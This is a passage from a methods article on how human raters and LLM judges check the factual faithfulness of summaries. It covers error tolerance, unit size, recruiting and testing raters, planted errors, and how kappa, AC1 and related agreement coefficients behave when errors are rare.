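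| OLMo-3-7B | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.29 | 0.14 / 0.26 |

The mean did better for all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of the five on each of the other two benchmarks, where most of the differences were small. Zhang and colleagues argue that small differences do not rule out averaging by the raters, because in their simulations the two correlations were nearly equal even when 40% to 60% of the labels came from averaging.

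They also looked for the errors directly, by picking out summaries labelled "faithful" in which each of the five judges had flagged at least one bad sentence. These made up 2% of the accepted summaries on AggreFact-CNN, 40% on AggreFact-Other, 7% on DiverSumm and 14% on HaluEval. They reviewed up to 25 of these summaries per benchmark and confirmed errors in 10 of 13 flagged sentences on AggreFact-CNN, 22 of 28 on AggreFact-Other, 5 of 10 on DiverSumm and 24 of 27 on HaluEval. The other six on AggreFact-Other were unclear.

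The review confirmed clear errors in some accepted summaries. In one, Barcelona are six points clear, but in the article the manager is six games away from winning the title. Whether other confirmed errors count depends on the definition of an error. At least three of the five on DiverSumm were leftover text such as "This report will be updated as events warrant", which many raters would not consider a factual claim.

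### Tolerance or oversight

The review cannot show why raters accepted those summaries. They may have noticed the errors and forgiven them, or missed them. Suppose a rater applies the all-parts rule strictly but misses each bad sentence 40% of the time. They would reject 60% of summaries with one bad sentence, 84% of those with two (1 − 0.4²) and 94% of those with three. Acceptance would rise with the share of good sentences, as it would if the rater were averaging, even though they reject every summary in which they notice an error.

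Missing errors in this way can reverse the order of the two correlations. Suppose each summary has three sentences, each with an 80% chance of being right, and the judge errs on 10% of sentences. If a strict rater misses nothing, their label has a correlation of 0.68 with the minimum and 0.65 with the mean, as the proof predicts. If the rater misses 40% of bad sentences, the correlations are 0.48 and 0.50, so the mean correlates better even though the rater tolerates no error they notice. The proof does not cover this rater, because it assumes that the number of good sentences fully determines the human verdict.

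*HaluEval* has a more basic problem because people did not label its summaries at all. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) took 10,000 existing news summaries from CNN/DailyMail and treated them as faithful. They then had ChatGPT write a false counterpart to each and choose the most plausible versions. People labelled only a separate part of the dataset, 5,000 ChatGPT replies to general queries. *Averaging Bias* describes in its appendix how the summaries were made, but its main results still treat the summaries' labels as human.

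HaluEval therefore cannot provide evidence about raters, and the 24 errors confirmed there are flaws in the news sites' own summaries. It does serve as an accidental control, because the mean beat the minimum for all five judges on labels that no rater had given. Something other than human averaging can therefore produce the pattern. One possible cause is false flags by the judges, who were told to reject a sentence when in doubt. Another is the leftover web text in some of the news summaries.

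That leaves AggreFact-Other as the only benchmark with human labels on which all five judges gave the same result. But the program that split its texts into sentences often cut them in the wrong places. Zhang and colleagues labelled 54% of the sampled units as fragments or unclear. They excluded these units when estimating the judges' error rates, but not when calculating the correlations. Counting only the usable units, just 4% of the sampled items mixed good and bad sentences, and only mixed items can distinguish the mean from the minimum. For two judges, the maximum, which counts an item as good if any sentence in it is good, matched the human labels better than the mean did. Raters are unlikely to accept anything that contains one true sentence, so a better explanation is that the judges wrongly flagged fragments as errors.

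The evidence from AggreFact-CNN is weak too. The judges' error rates there come from 25 summaries, and the upper ends of their confidence intervals range from 22% to 26%, above the 17.5% limit. Also, for 618 of the 1,017 summaries, the original raters marked words, sentences or types of error, and researchers derived the overall label from those marks. Those raters had less opportunity to let good sentences offset bad ones than raters asked only for an overall impression.

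Another test in the same study is more convincing because people had judged whole sentences directly. Zhang and colleagues took about 10,000 sentences with human verdicts, split them into smaller claims and had the judges check each claim. The mean again beat the minimum, in all ten comparisons. The researchers then reviewed 20 sentences that people had accepted but in which all five judges had flagged a claim, and confirmed an error in nine. One of the sentences cites Resolution 20-0386 where the source has 21-0386. A rater probably overlooked the wrong digit rather than noticing it and deciding that the rest of the sentence made up for it. The other eleven flags were not confirmed, which suggests that the judges were often too strict.

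An experiment could test whether raters accept flawed summaries because they tolerate errors or because they miss them. Researchers would plant one clear error in each of several hundred accurate summaries and explain the all-parts rule to two groups of raters. One group would give only an overall verdict, while the other would judge every sentence before giving an overall verdict. Raters who mark a sentence as wrong and still accept the summary are tolerating the error. If almost nobody does this, and the second group rejects far more summaries than the first, then missed errors explain most of the first group's mistakes. Judging sentences first might make raters stricter, so a third group could give an overall verdict after the researchers had pointed out the error.

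The remedy depends on whether raters tolerate errors or miss them. Researchers can remove tolerance by collecting a verdict on each sentence and counting a summary as accurate only if every sentence is. Reducing missed errors takes more time or a second reader, because a rater can miss an error even when judging the sentence that contains it.

### The case against small units

A sentence or claim can be hard to judge on its own. *DnDScore* (2024) tested this with an automatic checker on claims from longer texts. Giving the checker the missing context changed 17% of its verdicts, nearly all from false to true. Human raters who see isolated claims may also wrongly mark some as false.

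Other errors appear only when sentences are read together. Suppose a summary of the Aldry item reads: "Engineers are testing the new girders. They cost £2.4 million." The second sentence looks right to a rater who sees it alone and finds the figure in the source, but in context it gives the cost of the whole repair as the cost of the girders. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) criticize automatic checkers, many of which check each sentence independently, for the same weakness. A simple solution for human raters is to show them each unit in context. Krishna and colleagues, for example, highlighted one clause at a time within the summary.

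Splitting sentences into claims requires further choices. "The county council closed the bridge in March" could be one claim or two, that the council closed the bridge and that the closure was in March. Someone could also add the claim that the county has a council. Each trivially true claim raises a summary's average score but not its minimum. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reviews earlier work in which the splitting method affected automatic verdicts but did not consistently improve them. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting helped when each smaller claim came with its own evidence and a reliable label, but could do harm when the evidence was coarse or the labels were noisy.

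When texts are split carefully, splitting errors can have little effect on scores. *VetScore* (2026), a system for checking answers about animal health, had problems in 11 of the 120 splits its developers examined. Correcting them changed the scores by an average of 0.07 for the affected texts and 0.006 across all 120.

Small units also produce more false alarms under the all-parts rule. If raters wrongly reject 2% of good units, independently of one another, about 6% of accurate three-sentence summaries will fail. If the same summaries are split into 20 claims each, 33% will fail. Raters may make fewer mistakes on simpler units, but the error rate per claim would have to fall to about 0.3% to bring the failure rate back to 6%. Having a second rater confirm each flag would remove many of the false alarms and take much less work than having two people read everything.

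For short news summaries, a sensible default is for judges to give a yes-or-no verdict on each sentence in context, and for the overall verdict to be computed from those. Judging clause by clause is worth the extra work when sentences contain many facts, as Krishna and colleagues found in their story and article summaries.

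## Choosing raters and finding out what they miss

Changing the raters can change a measured error rate even more than changing the definition of an error. In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) had three groups judge the same machine-written summaries. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a site where people do small tasks for small payments, flagged 3% of the summaries as unfaithful. Freelancers from Upwork, where clients hire people for whole jobs, flagged 36%, and the researchers flagged 55%.

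Three language models each summarised the same 32 short stories, which amateurs had posted on Reddit. This gave 96 summaries, averaging 139 words. Raters had to decide whether the events and details in each summary matched the story, and to ignore any comments on the story's themes.

The three percentages come from a first batch of 33 summaries. Four workers from each platform judged each summary, which counted as faithful if at least three of the four accepted it. Subbiah and colleagues later merged the findings of several groups into one set of reference labels. By those labels, 8 of the 33 summaries were faithful. The MTurk workers had flagged a single summary, so they caught at most one of the 25 unfaithful ones.

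Across all 96 summaries, 37.5% were faithful by the merged labels. The counts below follow from the percentages in the study.

| Who judged, and how | First batch: flawed summaries caught (of 25) | First batch: false alarms (of 8) | All 96: flawed summaries caught (of 60) | All 96: false alarms (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk, whole summary | at most 1 | at most 1 | | |
| Upwork, whole summary | 12 | 0 | | |
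| Upwork, sentence by sentence | 15 | (0) | 35 | (0) |
| Researchers, after discussion | 18 | (0) | 43 | (0) |
| Upwork, with a list of possible errors from GPT-4 | 21 | 1 | 50 | 15 |
| Upwork, with a critique from Claude | 9 | 3 | | |
| Upwork, with GPT-4's arguments for and against one possible error | 16 | 3 | | |

The zeros in brackets tell us nothing about specificity, because the merged labels accept every error that those two groups reported.

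### High agreement, low sensitivity

Three freelancers who had passed a short test judged all 96 summaries sentence by sentence. Each earned $100 for the job and explained every rejection in writing. A summary failed if at least two of them rejected the same sentence. Their kappa was 0.85, close to perfect agreement, and researchers usually treat such labels as the truth.

The freelancers flagged 35 summaries. In 14 of them, all three freelancers rejected the same sentence, and in the other 21 only two did. The merged labels contain 60 flawed summaries, 20 easy to catch and 40 hard, so the freelancers' sensitivity was 35 out of 60, or 58%. Subbiah and colleagues write that the freelancers found two thirds of the errors, which is slightly too high if it refers to summaries.

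Raters who overlook the same error agree with one another, so agreement can be high while sensitivity is low. A kappa of 0.85 on several hundred sentences, most of them accurate, also hides weaker agreement on the few with errors. In 21 of the 35 flagged summaries, one of the three freelancers had accepted the faulty sentence.

Missed errors distort whatever researchers measure against the labels. When Subbiah and colleagues scored their own verdicts against the freelancers' labels, 19 summaries in which they had found a real error counted as false alarms. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 69%, barely above the best automatic checker's 67%. Against the merged labels, they scored 86% and the checker scored 65%, partly because their own verdicts went into those labels.

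### What each group found alone

Three of the researchers judged each summary as a whole and then resolved every disagreement through discussion, which took about ten hours. Before the discussion, all three had given the same verdict on only 46% of the summaries. Subbiah and colleagues conclude that even experts struggle to catch every error. Raters can also easily disagree when they give a long summary a single verdict, because overlooking one detail is enough to change it.

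Overlooked details probably don't explain all of the disagreement, though. Suppose three readers each independently catch half of the 60 flawed summaries and never flag an accurate one. They would all agree on a quarter of the flawed summaries and all 36 accurate ones, or 53% of the total. Since the researchers agreed less often than that, they probably also differed over what counted as an error, which is easy to do with fiction. They dropped some stories because they couldn't agree on what happened in them.

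In the third method, raters saw suggestions from GPT-4, which was instructed to list at least one possible inconsistency in every summary, with reasons. Three new freelancers wrote whether they agreed with each suggestion and then judged the summary. They caught 50 of the 60 flawed summaries, more than any other group, but also rejected 15 of the 36 accurate ones. One of those 15 calls a character named Hope a victim of a curse. GPT-4 listed this as an inconsistency on the grounds that the curse had targeted her father, and the raters agreed, although Hope says in the story that the curse fell on her too. Fourteen of the 15 false alarms came from the second batch, written by newer models, where the raters rejected half of the accurate summaries.

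Other kinds of AI help did worse. Freelancers who first read a critique by Claude caught 9 of the 25 flawed summaries in the first batch, while freelancers without help caught 12. The difference could be due to the small sample or the different raters, but a critique that ends with a judgment that the summary is broadly consistent may well reassure its readers.

Each of the three main methods caught flawed summaries that the other two missed. The freelancers working sentence by sentence caught two, including one that used the wrong pronouns for a male narrator. The researchers caught four such summaries. One of them names a terrier Tomorrow, but in the story the dog has only mistaken the words "I'll see you tomorrow" for its name. The freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions caught six. One of those summaries says the same man rejects and insults the protagonist, but in the story his husband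 insults her.

Subbiah and colleagues call a flawed summary easy if all three methods caught it and hard if any of them missed it. Easy errors tend to concern main events, such as whether a character agrees to go to rehab. Hard ones tend to concern small details or distortions of meaning that readers overlook. Newer models made more of these subtle errors. All three freelancers rejected the same sentence in 9 of the 15 flawed summaries they found from the older models, but in only 5 of the 20 from the newer ones. Even the newer models date from 2024 or earlier, so errors in today's summaries may be harder to see than most of those in this dataset.

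The overlap between two groups can be used to estimate roughly how many flawed summaries both missed, just as biologists estimate a fish population by marking some fish and counting how many they catch again. The researchers caught 24 of the 35 flawed summaries that the freelancers found, or 69%. If the 43 they found in total are also 69% of all flawed summaries, there are about 63, three more than the merged labels contain. The true number is probably higher, because both groups catch the easy errors, which inflates the overlap.

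### More raters of the same kind

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, measured how many crowd workers it takes to match experts. Two annotators from their lab labelled 140 sentences from 50 news summaries and merged their answers. The researchers also collected 14 crowd labels for each sentence and combined them with a statistical model that gives more weight to reliable workers. Agreement with the lab's labels was substantial with three workers per sentence and stopped improving at nine, where kappa was 0.74.

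These numbers may not hold for other summaries. The models of the time made cruder errors. For example, one summary said that Prince George was about to give birth. The workers also judged short summaries one sentence at a time, and the software highlighted the most similar sentence in the article. The plateau probably applies more widely, because adding raters corrects individual lapses but not mistakes that most raters share.

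Adding raters to a majority vote can make it less likely to catch an error. If each rater independently notices an error 60% of the time, a majority vote among three raters will catch it 65% of the time, and a vote among nine will catch it 73% of the time. If the error is subtler and each rater notices it only 30% of the time, a vote among three will catch it 22% of the time, and a vote among nine only 10%.

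If one flag is enough to count a summary as wrong, three raters will catch the subtle error 66% of the time. But if each rater also wrongly flags 5% of accurate summaries, three raters will together flag 14% of them, and nine will flag 37%. This rule therefore works only if someone checks the flags afterwards.

### Screening and training

Many studies select raters by their record on the platform. The MTurk workers who rated faithfulness for *SCURank* (2026) needed 500 completed tasks, a 90% approval rate and English as their main language. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) required more than 1,000 approved tasks and a 99% approval rate, then tested 200 workers who qualified. Of these, 62 failed an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers. Only 26 judged three summaries well enough to continue, and 12 of them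 finished ten longer tasks. Finding those 12 cost $514, or about $43 each.

The 12 workers agreed with one another more than three researchers did on the same tasks, but they agreed with experts less than Zhang, Mille and colleagues had hoped. The longer tasks also asked whether a summary covered the important points, so passing them showed that a worker had stamina but not that they were good at finding errors.

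Raters differ more clearly when they are tested on planted errors. Krishna and colleagues used such a test to select raters. MTurk workers with good records were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, and their kappa was 0.15. Upwork freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71.

Passing an easy screening test doesn't show that a rater will catch harder errors. Subbiah and colleagues required freelancers to answer every question correctly in a trial with one four-sentence summary, whose only error was a promotion that the story never mentions. The freelancers who passed later missed about two in five flawed summaries. *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses* (2024) required raters to answer six of seven questions correctly, then included a test item for every four summaries they judged. The researchers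 took these items from an older dataset, choosing sentences on which the original raters had been unanimous. Such items show whether a rater is still paying attention, but they don't test for errors that careful readers disagree about.

Raters can also be better at one type of error than another. In *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022), MTurk workers who had passed a test of three real tasks agreed moderately well on whether a summary contained information missing from the source (alpha of 0.56), but much less on whether it distorted information that was in the source (alpha of 0.19). A good test therefore needs to include both types of error.

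Some studies train raters as well as test them. For *SNaC* (2022), a study of the coherence of book summaries, candidates annotated two summaries that experts had already marked and received individual feedback on where they differed from the experts. The researchers then hired 11 of the candidates. Other studies check raters during the work. In *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020), workers had to explain each verdict and spend at least 30 seconds on the task. They also had to accept a sentence copied from the article and reject one made by mixing two of its sentences. Workers who passed all the checks earned an 85-cent bonus on top of a base payment of 15 cents.

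Knowing the subject doesn't guarantee careful checking. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a 100-admission trial of AI-written summaries of hospital stays. Residents (doctors in training) edited the AI drafts less than those written by physicians, even though the senior doctors who reviewed the drafts found more inaccuracies in the AI ones. The residents' job was to complete a document, and a well-written draft may have looked complete.

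### Planted errors

To measure sensitivity directly, researchers can plant errors. They take summaries that careful readers have found accurate, change a fact in some of them, and mix both kinds into the raters' normal work. The share of altered summaries that raters flag is an estimate of sensitivity, and the share of unaltered ones they accept is an estimate of specificity. Both estimates are imprecise without a fair number of summaries. If a rater catches 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated sensitivity is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 74%. With 120 out of 200, it narrows to between 53% and 67%.

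The result applies to real errors only if the planted ones are as hard to find. If someone changes "eleven weeks" to "seven weeks" in the Aldry summary, a rater can catch the error by comparing two numbers. The summary's original error about the buses is harder to catch because no single word reveals it. The freelancers hired by Krishna and colleagues were right 90% of the time when checking story summaries for planted errors, while those hired by Subbiah and colleagues caught only 58% of summaries with real ones. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first also counts accurate text that the raters accepted. But we would expect a gap in this direction if planted errors are easier to find.

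Researchers who test AI reviewers have the same problem. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and notes that nobody knows how these compare with the errors in real papers. The best system caught 71 and all the systems together caught 93, so it also helps to combine AI reviewers that miss different errors. All seven errors that every system missed were deletions.

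Realistic omissions are hard to plant. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tried to remove every trace of a fact from notes of medical consultations, and only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. In most of the others, the fact survived elsewhere in the note or the text no longer read naturally. It is unclear whether people miss omissions more often than other errors. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, suggests that omissions are hard to identify because the reader has to recognise what is absent. However, Fox and colleagues cite a planted-error study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors.

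Researchers can instead test raters on real errors from earlier studies, such as the hard cases in the story summaries. These are more lifelike than planted errors, but someone found every one of them, so the test leaves out errors that everybody missed. Researchers know where planted errors are even if no rater finds them. A test that includes both kinds assesses raters better than a test with either alone.

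### When errors are rare

Errors are usually common in the tests given to raters but rare in a good model's summaries, and people tend to miss things that seldom turn up. The evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that experimenters have raised the share of missed targets from 10% to between 30% and 40% just by making targets rarer. Radiologists and airport screeners show the same tendency. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage task in which misses increased fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

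Researchers have several explanations for why people miss rare targets. People who expect no target want more evidence before they report one, and they may stop looking sooner. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared searches in which 10% or 50% of displays had a target and attributed most misses to wandering attention.

The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to correct. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven experiments on ways to reduce it, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also led to more false alarms.

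Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had better results with planted targets. In one experiment, 50 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. When the researchers mixed in another 50 displays that all contained a T, and showed the students afterwards where each added T was, the students found more of the original Ts without raising more false alarms. Later experiments suggested that the planted targets helped by making targets seem more common, and that they mostly helped people find targets of the same kind. If the same holds for summaries, planting wrong numbers would help raters notice other wrong numbers but not false causes.

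Bonuses might also help raters find more errors. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards for different targets helped people detect rare ones, though rarity still affected detection more than reward did. A study of summaries could pay a bonus for each error that an adjudicator confirms, since paying for every flag would encourage false alarms.

None of these experiments involved checking a text, and in many of them people learned whether they were right, which raters of summaries seldom do. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which feedback made people more reluctant to report rare targets. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead broadened their idea of a category as it became rarer. Raters with few real errors to find might therefore start flagging trivial ones, which would lower specificity rather than sensitivity. To test this directly,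 researchers could give two groups the same flawed summaries, mixed with a few accurate ones for one group and many for the other.

Until someone runs such a test, it is risky to assume that sensitivity measured on a set where half the summaries are flawed also holds when only 2% are. What raters hear about the error rate may also matter. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer looked up more figures when researchers told it, truthfully, that the drafts contained more errors. People may react the same way, so a hint like the one Goyal and Durrett gave their crowd workers should be accurate or left out.

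### A procedure for recruiting and checking raters

The steps below are for a study that needs an error rate for about 1,000 summaries. The sample sizes are suggestions.

1. Recruit people who write, edit or check texts for a living, and add specialists if the sources are technical. Ignore platform approval rates. Base the pay on how long it takes to read the source properly.
2. Teach the written rules with about ten summaries that experts have already adjudicated, and explain each mistake to the candidate individually.
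3. Test the candidates on about 40 new summaries, half of them flawed. Include distortions, additions, false connections and misleading omissions, and use real errors as well as planted ones. Set separate minimums for flawed summaries caught and accurate ones accepted, since a rater who accepts everything would otherwise score 50%.
4. Have two raters judge each summary separately, sentence by sentence, and give a written reason for each flag. A single flag is enough to send the summary to adjudication. If each rater catches 60% of flawed summaries and wrongly flags 5% of accurate ones, independently, together they will catch 84% and wrongly flag about 10%. With 20 flawed summaries among the 1,000, the adjudicator will have about 112 to check.
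5. Choose an adjudicator who was not one of the two raters, and hide which model wrote the summary and how many raters flagged it. The adjudicator checks each reason against the source and the rules. If the rules don't settle a case, add a rule and apply it to earlier cases too.
6. Draw at random about 100 summaries that neither rater flagged, and have someone check them by another method, such as going through a list of errors suggested by an AI. The adjudicator reviews these finds as well. If they turn up several real errors, the first two readings missed too many, and the whole set needs a further reading.
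7. Throughout the study, mix in planted errors and summaries known to be accurate, without telling raters which they are. Keep planted errors infrequent and vary their type. Leave all these test items out of the error count, but use them to estimate sensitivity and specificity, which a later correction of the error rate will need.
8. Publish each rater's first verdicts alongside the adjudicated labels, so that readers can see how many errors the first reading missed and how many flags the adjudicator overturned.

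## Measuring agreement between raters

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of summaries to which two raters give the same label. But two raters who accept every summary without reading it agree 100% of the time, and if errors are rare, nobody could tell from their labels that they hadn't read the summaries. Statisticians have therefore devised coefficients that subtract the agreement expected by chance, but disagree about how to define chance agreement.

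### Computing kappa by hand

Suppose two raters, A and B, judge the same 100 summaries.

| | B flags | B accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| A accepts | 10 | 74 | 84 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 10 + 74 = 84 summaries, so raw agreement is 0.84. To estimate chance agreement, the psychologist Jacob Cohen imagined that each rater hands out labels at random but keeps to their own flagged rate, here 16% for A and 20% for B. They would then both flag 0.16 × 0.20 = 0.032 of the summaries and both accept 0.84 × 0.80 = 0.672, which makes 0.704 in all. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

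kappa = (0.84 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704) = 0.136 / 0.296 = 0.46

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. The other common coefficients have the same form, (observed − expected) / (1 − expected), and differ mainly in how they calculate expected agreement. In the table, a and b are the two raters' flag rates, and f is their average, 0.18.

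| Coefficient | Expected agreement | Idea of chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) | Each rater labels at random, at their own flagged rate | 0.46 |
| Fleiss' kappa | f² + (1 − f)² | All raters label at random, at one shared flagged rate | 0.46 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | almost the same as for Fleiss' kappa | Labels come at random from the pool of all labels given | 0.46 |
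| Gwet's AC1 | 2f(1 − f) | Raters guess only on some items, by tossing a fair coin | 0.77 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among three or more raters. The observed agreement is the share of pairs of raters who agree on a summary, averaged over all summaries. If n raters judge a summary and k of them flag it, the share for that summary is [k(k − 1) + (n − k)(n − k − 1)] / [n(n − 1)]. For example, when three raters split two to one, one pair in three agrees.

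Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement: alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement). *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) explains that alpha can handle missing labels and treat some disagreements as larger than others, such as ratings of 1 and 5 compared with ratings of 4 and 5. For yes-or-no labels with none missing, alpha differs from Fleiss' kappa only by a small correction that shrinks as the number of summaries grows.

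### What the base rate does to kappa

Suppose two raters each catch 70% of flawed summaries and wrongly flag 5% of good ones, and their mistakes are independent. They rate 4,000 summaries, 10% of which contain an error.

Of the 400 flawed summaries, both raters flag 196 (0.7 × 0.7 × 400) and both accept 36. Of the 3,600 good ones, both wrongly flag 9 and both accept 3,249. They therefore agree on 3,490 of the 4,000, or 87.25%. Each rater flags 280 flawed summaries and 180 good ones, which is 11.5% of the total. Expected agreement is 0.115² + 0.885² = 0.7964, and

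kappa = (0.8725 − 0.7964) / (1 − 0.7964) = 0.37

The table below shows the same calculation for other base rates. The last column shows how often one rater also flags a summary that the other flagged.

| Base rate | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Flags shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74% | 0.45 | 0.52 | 66% |
| 10% | 87% | 0.37 | 0.84 | 45% |
| 2% | 90% | 0.14 | 0.88 | 19% |

The raters are equally good in every row, but as errors become rarer, raw agreement rises and kappa falls sharply. A reader who saw only one of these measures would wrongly conclude that the raters' skill had changed.

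It is tempting to call the fall in kappa an illusion, but something real lies behind it. When half the summaries are flawed, 93% of each rater's flags are correct. At a base rate of 2%, only 22% are correct, and the rest are false alarms that the other rater seldom repeats. The flags really are less reproducible. For two such raters, kappa works out as

kappa = (sensitivity + specificity − 1)² × p(1 − p) / [f(1 − f)]

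where p is the base rate and f the flagged rate. The first factor, 0.65² here, depends on the raters alone, and the rest depends on the set they were given. Two studies can therefore report different kappas for equally skilled raters simply because one used a better summarization model.

### Three comparisons on the same claims

A real example comes from *EJAI* (Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system of the same name that answers residents' questions about data centers from a collection of reports and public comments. To test two LLM judges, four researchers working in pairs labelled 185 claims from the system's answers as supported or unsupported by the retrieved text, with two people judging each claim. The last column below is derived from the study's agreement figures and flag counts.

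| Comparison (faithfulness) | Raw agreement | AC1 | Kappa | Human flags that the other party shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 88.6% | 0.86 | 0.34 | 14 of 35 |
| GPT-4o and human | 90.0% | 0.89 | 0.20 | 6 of 35 |
| GPT-6-Astra and human | 85.1% | 0.81 | 0.27 | 15 of 35 |

Pačes-Wiles and colleagues count a judge as reliable if it agrees with people as well as people agree with one another. By raw agreement and AC1, GPT-4o agrees with people even better than that. By kappa it falls short, and the last column shows why. GPT-4o flagged only 7 of the 185 claims and missed 29 of the 35 human flags. It agreed with the raters so often because both it and they accepted nearly every claim. GPT-6-Astra has the lowest raw agreement because it flagged more claims, 25 in all, but it shared the humans' flags about as often as a second human did.

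The raters also judged whether each claim had support from the source cited in the same sentence. They agreed slightly less often here, 86.5% of the time, but their kappa was much higher, at 0.53. These figures imply that they flagged about 17% of claims, compared with 9.5% for faithfulness, so they would have agreed less often by chance.

These kappas are all imprecise because there were so few flags. Even if we treat the 185 claims as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the humans' kappa of 0.34 runs from roughly 0.12 to 0.56. The study is good evidence that the coefficients can rank judges differently, but only weak evidence about which judge is better.

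### Does AC1 repair kappa or flatter the raters?

The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1 for cases in which raters agree on nearly everything but Cohen's kappa is low. Gwet's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients* argues that raters label easy items for good reasons and guess, if at all, on hard ones. Kappa treats every label as a possible guess, so it attributes to chance much of the real agreement on summaries that clearly have no factual errors.

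AC1 subtracts only the agreement on items where at least one rater guesses. Nobody knows which items those are, so Gwet estimates their share from the labels as 4f(1 − f), where f is the share of items that raters flag. This estimate is 1 when raters flag half of the items and approaches 0 when they give almost all items the same label. A coin-toss guess produces agreement half the time, so the expected agreement is 2f(1 − f).

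Many researchers now use AC1 when one label dominates. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) uses it instead of kappa for that reason. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports both and attributes its low kappas to skewed labels. The lowest, 0.000, occurred where one annotator gave the same answer every time.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, object that 2f(1 − f) is also the probability that two independent raters who each flag a share f of summaries will *disagree*. On their reading, AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which they find counterintuitive. AC1 can also be high when agreement is no better than chance. Suppose two raters each flag 10% of summaries at random. They agree 82% of the time and their kappa is 0, but their AC1 is 0.78. If they instead never flag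 the same summary, they agree on 80%, the lowest figure possible at those rates. Kappa is then −0.11, while AC1 is still 0.76.

The best evidence for AC1 comes from an experiment with known answers. In *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) had more than 300 people judge the lengths of bars on a screen. On hard items people were in effect guessing between the two longest bars. Two guessers agree on the wrong bar as often as on the right one, so the researchers doubled the number of wrong agreements to calculate how many agreements were luck. They grouped the judgements into 384 sessions of 100 pairs each. True reliability, meaning agreement without the luck, averaged 0.56, compared with 0.60 for AC1, 0.69 for raw agreement and 0.24 for Cohen's kappa. In the sessions with answers split 99 to 1, true reliability was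 also 0.56, but AC1 was 0.62 and kappa 0.04. Raw agreement, however, was the best guide to which sessions were more reliable.

This experiment is evidence against using kappa to estimate how much people guess, but checking summaries differs from it in two ways. First, a person who cannot decide between two bars has no reason to prefer either, whereas a tired rater who has found nothing wrong will probably accept the summary. Guesses that lean towards the common label produce far more chance agreement than coin tosses do. Second, Zhao and colleagues gave full credit for agreement on the common answer, but in a study of errors, most people want to know whether raters agree about the rare one.

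AC1 is therefore a poor fix, because it removes the alarmingly low score without showing whether the raters found the same errors. A kappa of zero is reasonable for a rater who accepted every summary, since that rater has shown no ability to tell good summaries from bad. The sample may have contained too few errors to test that ability. Menzner and Leidner (2026) argue in *Multi-Label Agreement* that the coefficients measure different things. They advise researchers to choose one before seeing the results and to report at least one other beside it.

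### "Moderate", "substantial", "almost perfect"

Papers often translate kappa into words with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". Landis and Koch admitted that the divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out, but recommended them as a useful guide.

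The scale's words depend on the base rate of errors as well as on how good the raters are. The imaginary raters who catch 70% of errors are "moderate" at a base rate of 50%, "fair" at 10% and "slight" at 2%. Applying the scale to AC1 is even more misleading, because AC1 is usually higher than kappa when labels are skewed. The humans in the EJAI study would be "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1 on the same 185 claims. Vach and Gerke say the scale should never be used for AC1.

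Mixing coefficients in one table causes similar confusion. In *UniSumEval*, a set of labelled summaries, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) report an alpha of 0.60 for checking whether sentences are faithful and an AC1 of 0.88 for checking whether key facts are valid. They chose AC1 for the second figure because nearly all the key facts were valid. Because the coefficients differ, readers can't conclude from these figures that raters found checking key facts easier.

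### Agreement is not correctness

The two raters described earlier, with 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity, have a kappa of 0.37 if their mistakes are independent and 10% of summaries are flawed. If the same person trained them both, and they miss exactly the same 30% of flawed summaries and wrongly flag the same 5% of good ones, their kappa is 1, even though their labels are no more accurate than before.

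*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) separates random error, which varies unpredictably from item to item, from systematic error, which pushes labels in a consistent direction. Random error lowers agreement, but systematic error that raters share does not, so it can bias a result even when agreement is high. This is how the freelancers who judged story summaries for Subbiah and colleagues could reach a kappa of 0.85 and still miss two in five flawed summaries.

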